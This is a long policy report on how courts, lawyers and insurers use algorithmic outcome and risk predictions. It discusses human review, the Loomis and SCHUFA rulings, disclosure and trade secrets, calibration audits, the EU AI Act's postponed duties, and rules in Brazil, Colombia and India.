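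Green compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms, and found little evidence that people can meet them. Reviewers who are free to disagree often reject good advice and accept bad advice. Explanations can make them trust a recommendation more, even when it is wrong. Training reduces over-reliance but does not eliminate it. In simulated cases, risk scores also led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight than other considerations. A judge who rejects a score could therefore still focus on how dangerous the defendant is, rather than on whether he would lose his job if jailed.

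Human review falls short partly because the task is hard. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

Green's second criticism is that a promise of human review makes people more willing to accept a bad tool. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court required a list of concerns about COMPAS to accompany the score. It then upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to show judges a score that may not change any. A defender of the ruling could reply that a score may tip close cases without controlling the rest, but in those close cases the score would still change the sentence.

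Human review also makes it easier to blame the reviewer. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. He had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the suppliers were more responsible than the detectives. A court that buys a poor risk score can likewise blame the judges who followed it.

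Green is too pessimistic about reviewers in general. Judges in Dane County made fewer errors than their score did, and a tenth of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city outperformed theirs. Green also cites a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. But nobody could have known in advance which reviewers would do well, and this supports his main proposal. He wants an agency to show by experiment, first with members of the public and then with its own staff, that people make better decisions with the algorithm than without it. The agency would publish the evidence, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the tool before anyone used it.

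### When a score counts as the decision

The GDPR's restriction on "solely" automated decisions would be easy to avoid if a company could produce a score and leave someone else to act on it. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it gave her her score and outlined its method. It said the factors it used and their weights were trade secrets, and that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

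Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The court held that calculating a score can itself be a decision. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and the German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The score therefore affected OQ significantly, and SCHUFA had made an automated decision, provided that lenders "draw strongly" on its scores. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the court reasoned, nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

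Such a score is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. People scored under the contract or consent exceptions can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning could extend to civil claims. Suppose a company sells insurers a score for injury claims, and one insurer almost always refuses to negotiate claims that score below 20. The company could no longer safely say that it only supplies information, and a claimant could ask it how the score works. A law firm that rejects clients because of a supplier's score might create the same obligation, if a court agreed that losing a lawyer is a significant enough effect. The firm could try to avoid the ban by asking clients for explicit consent, but it would then have to offer human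 review.

A forecast that a judge reads alongside the evidence is much less likely to count as a decision. The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the automated decisions* that a score may fall outside the rule if its user relies heavily on other factors, and that "draws strongly" needs further guidance. The ruling is even less likely to cover criminal courts, because the GDPR does not apply to criminal investigations. A separate EU directive places similar limits on criminal law enforcement agencies, but a defendant would have to persuade a court to interpret it in the same way. The rules may also change, because the Council of the EU announced in October, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that member states had agreed a position on simplifying EU data protection law.

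Even where the ruling applies, it may be hard to prove that someone draws strongly on a score, because people can agree with a score without relying on it, as the Dane County trial showed. Some official guidance still treats frequent agreement as a sign that review is not meaningful, but a company could satisfy that test by having its staff override a few correct scores.

### Why a human signature reassures people

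People may judge human review by whether it happens rather than whether it works. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated bail, sentencing and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. According to NJB's announcement of a seminar on the research, also titled *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the human's review was either thorough or brief, and each participant was randomly assigned to see one version.

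Participants thought decisions by an algorithm alone were less fair than human ones, as did participants in the 2021 study of robot judges. Giving a human the final say, even one who barely looked at the case, eliminated this difference among white and conservative participants but only reduced it among Black liberals.

Courts can find this reassuring. People are more likely to obey the law if they think its procedures are fair, so a court that adopts a good tool needs to know that it won't lose the public's trust. Participants may also have cared mainly that someone was accountable for the decision. That is reasonable, and a judge is equally accountable whether they spend two minutes on a case or twenty.

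But the same result gives courts little incentive to review cases properly. Spending two minutes on each of 1,000 cases takes about 33 hours, while spending twenty minutes takes about 333. If the public considers both equally fair, the extra 300 hours will look like waste to anyone who measures only public approval. Chen and colleagues call this danger "human-washing", because nominal review can make a badly flawed algorithm seem legitimate. The effect was weaker among Black liberals. This may be because a human signature is less reassuring to people who have less trust in the people who run the courts, though the experiments were not designed to test that explanation.

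The participants were also judging other people's cases, and a defendant who learns that a judge spent two minutes on his own case may feel differently. Opinions can also change. *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, predicts that people may eventually call for AI to make government decisions.

A court may learn more by asking people to explain their views than by asking them to rate fairness. For a February study, *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 488 Germans. Participants read about AI that gives legal advice and AI that reads both sides' documents and proposes a settlement. They identified a wide range of risks and benefits and weighed them against each other, for example cheaper access to justice against the danger of bias. Kieslich and colleagues object that companies and experts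 now make most of these judgments without having to consult the public. A court could use a similar survey to find out what people expect a reviewer to do, and then check whether its reviewers do it.

### Reviews that could change the result

A judge could record a provisional decision before she sees the prediction. Green cites studies in which this helped people use algorithms, although experiments by Agudo and colleagues give reason for doubt. The court could at least count how often the prediction changed a judge's mind. But this step saves no time, so a court that bought the software to clear a backlog will be tempted to skip it. It is also pointless for software that drafts judgments, since a judge who has written her own decision doesn't need a draft.

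Courts could also require judges to give reasons whether they follow a prediction or depart from it. Some agencies ask for a written justification, and a supervisor's approval, only when staff override the algorithm. Suppose a judge hears 20 cases and would depart from the prediction in four. If she has to give reasons only for departures, and each set takes 15 minutes to write, she could save an hour by agreeing with every prediction. If she instead had to write for three minutes in every case, she would spend the same hour whatever she decided. The reasons should mention something from the hearing or the file that the software did not use, because a language model can write general reasons for any result in seconds.

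Human review doesn't work as a safeguard without a limit on caseload. In a seven-hour day, a judge can spend 20 minutes on each of 21 cases or five minutes on each of 84. Without a limit, a court may use the time that software saves to give each judge more cases, until judges don't have time to disagree with the software's predictions. But if a court with too few judges limits their caseloads, some defendants will wait longer in jail for a hearing. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, reports that 68% of state courts had staff shortages in the past year.

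Courts can monitor how often reviewers override the software, but a high rate does not mean that the review is good. Suppose a tool gives a yes-or-no answer in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100. One reviewer overrides 100 answers at random. She corrects about 10 errors and adds about 90, leaving about 180 errors. Another reviewer overrides half as many answers, but 40 of those 50 were wrong, so she leaves only 70 errors. A court therefore has to check a sample of overrides and agreements, and compare them by race, to find out whether review is helping. It could also plant wrong predictions in reviewers' training cases and see how many they catch.

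For some decisions, the safest design is to show no prediction. The R Street Institute describes two federal judges, Allison Goddard and Xavier Rodriguez, who use AI to search records or prepare questions for hearings but do not use it for bail or custody decisions. Green would rule out algorithms when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is not trustworthy. When a decision needs little discretion and the tool is very reliable, he would rely mainly on the algorithm, because too much human involvement could make the results worse.

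### The four risk levels in practice

American state courts have a scheme for matching review to risk. The National Center for State Courts, which advises them, developed it with the Thomson Reuters Institute. *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts, 2025) presented the first version in February, and *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts, 2025) presented a fuller one in August. The table uses the August version.

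| Risk | Examples | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Summarising meetings, retrieving data from routine filings | Supervise the output |
| Moderate | Legal research, transcribing recordings | Check sources and accuracy |
| High | Drafting an opinion, predicting risk for bail or sentencing, suggesting how a case will end | Review and revise the output, and make the decision |
| Unacceptable | Automating decisions about jail, family or housing; judging whether a witness is credible | Decide without AI |

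The risk levels can change. Drafting an opinion went from moderate risk in February to high risk by August. The higher level makes sense because a judge who starts from a finished draft may never consider the other result.

The line between high and unacceptable risk is the hardest to draw. The August guide treats a risk score for bail as high-risk, so a judge may use it if she reviews it actively. But the guide also rules out AI where even an initial assessment could improperly influence the final decision, "even if subconsciously". Kentucky's judges became more lenient when they were given a recommendation that contained no new information about the defendant, so it is hard to be confident that any score shown before a decision would pass this test. A court could reduce the conflict by having judges decide before they see the score, and by withholding the score entirely if it found from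 its own records that judges still changed correct decisions after seeing it.

The scheme also leaves out most of what a reviewer needs. It requires active human engagement for high-risk uses, but it doesn't set a minimum time for each case or require written reasons for agreeing with the software. A court that adopted it would have to add those rules itself.

The August guide offers lawyers less guidance because it discusses outcome predictions mainly as an aid to judges. If Pattie's lawyer uses a forecast to check her own view of the claim, a rating of moderate risk seems about right, since she knows the file and Pattie can question her advice. If the firm uses the same forecast to reject callers automatically, the risk is at least high, because a mistake could end a good claim before any lawyer has read it. A sensible minimum would be for a lawyer to speak to each caller before seeing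 the forecast, and for a second lawyer to review a random sample of rejected callers.

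## Disclosure, audit and the rules now in force

A judge who reviews a score and a defendant who disputes it need to know how the software produced it and how often it is wrong. Disclosure helps people challenge a single prediction. An audit tests a tool across many cases, which a single defendant can't do. Several countries now impose some version of these duties on courts, but few rules cover the forecasts that lawyers and insurers use privately.

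### State v. Loomis

In 2013, Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences, claiming that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges: trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges, but on terms that let the judge consider them at sentencing.

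The judge received a background report with COMPAS scores that put Loomis at high risk on all three scales: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. The prosecutor nevertheless cited them as a factor in the sentence, and the judge told Loomis that his COMPAS scores put him at high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk scores. The two sentences totaled 11 years, six in prison and five under supervision.

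Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept its formula a trade secret. He also objected that the score described a group of people rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. In July 2016, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*.

On secrecy, the court pointed out that the COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers, including that police had arrested Loomis 12 times. He could check those answers and argue that other facts made the score wrong. This lets a defendant correct clerical errors, such as a wrong number of arrests, but it doesn't help if the answers are correct and the score is too high because the formula gives arrests too much weight. A defence expert also testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis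 with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

Because COMPAS's method was secret, the court also never established how it used sex. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court accepted the use of sex because it thought this made the scores more accurate, and it noted that Loomis had not brought a separate claim under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

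The ruling lets judges consider a COMPAS score, though not as the deciding factor on supervision in the community, and forbids them to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any background report that includes a score must also warn the judge of five things:

- The maker has kept the weighting of the factors secret.
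- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Its makers developed COMPAS to help corrections staff with treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

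These warnings are better than nothing, but they contain no numbers. A judge who reads that some studies have "raised questions" can't tell whether to discount the score slightly or ignore it. Local error rates for each racial group would help her more. The court did say officials should update the warnings as new evidence appeared.

The limits are also hard to enforce because usually only the judge knows how much a score mattered. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. The trial judge had mentioned the score when he ruled out probation, yet the Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that he had given it "little or no weight". The court relied partly on his later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, though a judge whose sentence is under appeal has a reason to say that.

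Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court did not understand the tool. At oral argument, the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had refused a brief from Northpointe, though she thought the court "needed all the help it could get". She would have required trial judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

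The majority said it could not assess the research on COMPAS. The ruling therefore establishes when Wisconsin judges may look at a score without settling whether the score is any good. The company that sells COMPAS, equivant, still used the ruling for marketing. Its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* announced that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing, although it quoted the condition that judges use it properly.

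### Trade secrets and who should learn what

Companies keep their methods secret so that competitors can't copy them. That interest is legitimate, but the secret may be worth less than it seems. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model that used only four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. Another argument for secrecy is that defendants who knew the weights would adjust their answers. They could change what they say about their friends or drug use, but not their criminal records, on which COMPAS mostly relies.

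Section 19-1910 of the Idaho Code, enacted in 2019, lets the public inspect, audit and test the data and documents that developers used to build or validate a pretrial tool. A defendant may review all the calculations and data behind his own score, and neither the developer nor the user of the tool may invoke trade secrecy to block disclosure in a criminal case. The law would not have helped Loomis even in Idaho, because it covers tools for decisions before trial and the court considered his score at sentencing. It also does not provide defendants with a statistician to interpret the data, and few people waiting in jail can pay for one.

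A less drastic solution is to show the method only to someone who must keep it confidential. The EU's highest court took roughly this approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), another case about credit scores. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person concerned may see. A criminal court could likewise let a defence expert inspect a score's formula under a confidentiality order. It would be easier to let the defence run the tool with different answers. If changing 12 arrests to six moved Loomis from high to medium risk, his lawyer could question whether those six arrests should matter so much.

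Not everyone needs the same information. A sensible division would be as follows.

| Who | What they should learn |
|---|---|
| Defendant with a risk score | The answers entered, the weight of each, the comparison group and the local error rates |
| Opponent in a lawsuit | Enough to test any forecast that the other side puts before the court |
| Client | That the lawyer used a forecast, what it predicts, how reliable it is and whether the lawyer agrees with it |
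| Public | Which tools the courts use, what they cost and how they performed in audits |

Disclosure to the opposing party is the most difficult case. A forecast that a lawyer uses only to plan her case deserves the same protection as her notes. But a party who shows a forecast to the other side to get a better settlement is using it as evidence. That party should then disclose which model produced the forecast, whether settlements counted as losses, and how many forecasts it ran before choosing this one.

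### What lawyers owe their clients

American lawyers already have professional duties that apply to forecasts. Most states have adopted some form of the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct. The association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, explains how those rules apply to generative AI. Under the opinion, a lawyer must understand a tool's limits and check its output as carefully as the task requires. She must also consult her client when the output will influence a significant decision, for example when she uses the tool to evaluate the likely outcome of a lawsuit. If Pattie's lawyer advises her to settle partly because a model gives her a 30% chance of winning, the lawyer should tell her about the model.

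Before uploading Pattie's file to a forecasting tool that learns from what users enter, the lawyer needs Pattie's informed consent, and a standard clause in the firm's contract is not enough. If the lawyer bills by the hour, she can charge only for the time she spends, not for the time the tool saves.

The duty to check the output is harder to apply to forecasts than to legal research. A lawyer can look up a citation to see whether the case exists, but nothing in Pattie's file can show whether her 30% forecast is right. The lawyer can check the tool's record instead. The firm could test the tool on cases that have ended, using only the documents the firm had when it took on each client. If the tool gave 40 of those clients about a 70% chance of winning and only 20 won, its forecasts were about 20 points too high, which is too large a gap to blame on chance. A firm that has never run such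 a test, and has no comparable results from the seller, has little basis for telling Pattie that the figure is reliable.

The opinion is advisory, because each state enforces its own rules. It concerns generative AI and doesn't directly address older statistical predictors, but the duties of competence and communication apply to any tool a lawyer uses.

### How to audit a prediction tool

The first step is to define who will use the tool and for what decision. Medvedeva and McBride put this first in their checklist for developers, because different users have different information. Someone considering an application to the European Court of Human Rights has her own account of events, usually in her own language, and perhaps the rulings of her country's courts. A law firm has its own submissions. ADELE, a research tool for Italian and Bulgarian VAT cases, accepts claims that users type in,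 but its developers did not train or test it on such claims, so its test results are a poor guide to how well it would serve those users.

The definition should be specific enough to test. "Helps judges with bail" is too vague. "Estimates for the judge, at the first hearing, how likely the defendant is to miss court in the next six months" specifies when the prediction is made, what outcome it covers and over what period.

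The auditor then tests the tool with only the information the user would have at that moment. Medvedeva and McBride allow developers to train a model on published judgments but not to test it on them, and they consider pending cases the most dependable test. But if cases take two years, the seller may have replaced the model before the results are in. An auditor can get a provisional answer sooner from finished cases with dated documents, while the test on pending cases continues.

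The checklist also covers whether users need explanations. Medvedeva and McBride think explanations based on law are essential if a system makes decisions in place of a judge or advises people without lawyers. They are useful but not essential for lawyers, who should supply their own. Legal experts should grade any explanations separately from the forecasts.

Calibration needs checking for each group of people and each court, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall figure. Suppose a tool gives each of 1,000 defendants a 20% risk of missing court, and 200 of them do: 150 of the 500 in the city court and 50 of the 500 in the rural court. The tool's overall figure is correct, but the actual rates were 30% and 10%, so it was wrong by ten points in both courts. In a group of only 25 defendants, a result of 20% could be off by about 16 points in either direction, so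 the auditor should say that the group is too small to judge rather than report that the tool passed.

The history of COMPAS shows why local tests matter. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin described a New York study that found the general COMPAS scale satisfactory. But a 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A later California study found that the general scale met the conventional standard of accuracy but the violence scale did not, so a court that used both would have needed a separate result for each.

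An accurate tool can still be useless if judges do as well without it. The auditor should compare the decisions of judges who see the prediction with those of judges who don't, as the researchers in Dane County did. The auditor should also compare the tool with a short public formula, like the one with four facts. If the formula does as well as the commercial product, the court can use it and avoid both the fee and the secrecy.

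Testing has to continue after launch. The court should record every prediction, the version of the software and the judge's decision, and keep withholding predictions in some randomly chosen cases. It should also retest the tool whenever the law changes. If a high court rules that a company employs any driver whose hours it sets, a model trained on older cases may still give Pattie a 30% chance even though her claim is now strong. The court should also retest after any update to the underlying language model, because it is then in effect using a new product.

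The court should adopt a rule for withdrawing the tool before the first audit results arrive. Suppose the rule says that the average forecast may not differ from the actual rate by more than five percentage points in any group of 500 cases. If the true rate is 30%, chance alone will produce a larger gap about 1.5% of the time. With ten such groups, a perfectly calibrated tool would fail about one audit in seven. The court should therefore retest the tool on new cases after a first failure, and stop using it if the same group fails again. If the tool affects who goes to jail, the court should suspend it during the retest.

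Someone other than the seller should do all this, and the court should publish the results. Medvedeva and McBride suggest "model cards", short standard reports on a model's intended users, benefits and harms. Their checklist is voluntary, so its influence depends on courts and law firms refusing to buy tools that don't meet it.

### The EU's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making some of these steps compulsory. Annex III (European Union, 2024) lists as high-risk any system intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, so it can include an arbitrator's software.

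The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of high-risk software, including software that drafts judgments and software that finds similar cases and suggests a decision based on how those cases ended. Its examples of uses that are not high-risk include transcribing hearings, assigning cases by workload and searching a database by keyword. Predicting the outcome of the case in front of a judge is not on the list, but it would very probably count as high-risk because it closely resembles suggesting a decision based on similar cases.

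A court can't take a system out of the high-risk category by having a judge make the final decision. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, though the Act requires such involvement. On this reading, the Act avoids the loophole in laws that apply only to decisions made "solely" by machines.

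Some checks on a finished draft are exempt. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that compares a judge's draft with the case file and lists facts she has not addressed, provided it doesn't suggest how to resolve them. The Act also exempts tools that detect departures from earlier decisions, as long as they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A tool that privately warns a judge that similar cases were usually decided the other way might qualify. But the warning is meant to make her reconsider, so a regulator could conclude that it influences her decision.

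Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. The design must also help these people stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the machine too much. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules are better than requiring only a signature, but neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing each case or requires courts to test whether their judges catch errors.

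None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Its stated reasons are that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

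The European Parliament and Council exempted high-risk systems launched before December 2027 from the duties on such systems, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court could therefore buy a predictor in November 2027 and use it for more than two and a half years before the duties applied. There is no such deadline for a system intended for private arbitration companies, and the seller can keep supplying the same model to others as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This gives sellers a reason to launch early and leave a flawed design alone, even though a good audit would often show that it needs changing.

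Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to criminal activity, so a score that relies on convictions may still be lawful.

Systems used by law firms appear to fall outside the high-risk category. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems used by lawyers, because lawyers do not act "on behalf of a judicial authority". The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised a final version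 by the end of the year. But the exclusion follows closely from the Act's wording, so the final version is unlikely to drop it.

### Brazil, Colombia and India

Brazil's Resolution 615 is already in force. The National Council of Justice, which supervises every court except the Supreme Court, issued it in March 2025 with a 120-day transition period. Isabela Ferrari, a federal judge who helped to draft the resolution, describes it in detail with her colleagues. It forbids courts to use AI to predict crime or reoffending from personality traits or behavioural profiles. Judges may use generative AI to summarise documents or help with drafting, but may not ask it what to decide. A person must review AI-generated text before it enters a decision, and courts must periodically audit high-risk systems.

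For outcome predictions, this is stricter than the EU's approach. A European judge will be able to use a high-risk predictor that meets the requirements, whereas a Brazilian judge who asks a language model who should win breaks the rules. She could still ask who is likely to win, which is a different question in theory, but the answer would name the same party. Brazilian caseloads also leave judges little time for the required human review. Ferrari and colleagues report that the average judge issues about 8.6 final rulings per working day, which leaves less than an hour for each in an eight-hour day, even without hearings and interim orders.

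Colombia's rules on judges' use of AI came from a single case. In January 2023, a judge in Cartagena had to decide whether a health insurer should cover an autistic child's treatment. He asked ChatGPT questions and included the answers in his ruling. The Constitutional Court reviewed the case in ruling T-323 of August 2024 and found no breach of due process, because the judge had consulted ChatGPT only after reaching and justifying his own decision. But it held that judges must disclose and explain their use of AI, verify its output and never let it replace their own reasoning. It also ordered the body that administers the courts to issue guidelines, which it did in December 2024.

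This ruling comes close to turning the advice to decide before seeing a prediction into a legal test. It has the same weakness as *Loomis*, because outsiders can rarely confirm what a judge thought before she saw the prediction. A provisional decision saved with the date and time would be better evidence than her memory.

India's high courts supervise the lower courts in their states. In July 2025, Kerala's high court issued a policy that forbids district judges to use AI to reach findings, orders or judgments under any circumstances. Courts must record each use of AI for other purposes, and violations can lead to disciplinary action. The ban is easier to understand than a system of risk levels, and supervisors can inspect the record, although it won't include a judge's private use of a chatbot on her own phone.

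Two international documents have influenced this debate, though neither is binding. The Council of Europe's ethical charter on AI in judicial systems (2018) calls for respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and control by the user. An appendix lists profiling judges and anticipating court decisions among the uses that need further scientific study, and advises "the most extreme reservations" about profiling individuals in criminal cases. UNESCO's guidelines for courts and tribunals (2025) similarly call for human oversight, transparency and audits. Defendants can cite either document, but neither gives them a right to see how a tool scored them.

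### Private forecasts and the duties that authorities enforce

Most disputes end without a judgment, and rules for courts don't apply to them. Suppose the delivery company's insurer offers Pattie $40,000 because its model gives her a 30% chance of winning. She accepts, and no judge sees the claim. Neither the EU's high-risk category nor Brazil's resolution would cover the insurer. It generally doesn't have to tell her that a model helped to set the offer, or whether the model is well calibrated. Her own lawyer would have to explain any forecast he uses, but if she has no lawyer, nobody is required to explain the insurer's forecast to her.

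A few laws partly fill this gap. In the EU, the SCHUFA ruling might help if the insurer almost always followed a supplier's score. France's ban would stop the insurer from profiling the judge, but not from predicting the award in other ways. Pattie would not learn how often the model is wrong under either rule.

Narrow duties could cover much of what is missing without opening lawyers' files. The law could require companies that sell forecasts to publish their calibration on pending cases and state what they count as a win. It could also require insurers to tell claimants without lawyers when a model influenced the offer. The first duty would be fairly easy to enforce, because anyone could compare the published figures with later results. The second would be harder to enforce, because an insurer could say that an employee had set the amount. The disclosure might also mean little to a claimant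 who can't afford advice.

So far, courts have mostly punished lawyers for invented citations, not for bad or undisclosed forecasts. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Ferrari and colleagues cite a similar warning from the High Court to British lawyers in June 2025. These cases came first because an opponent can expose a fake citation in minutes, while a client who relied on a bad forecast when settling will probably never learn that it was bad.

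Consumer protection law may be the most promising way to police the forecasts themselves. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The commission alleged that the company had not tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The same reasoning could apply to a company that advertises 85% accuracy without a fair test. A regulator could ask the company for its evidence without seeing any client's file or deciding whether a particular forecast was wrong.
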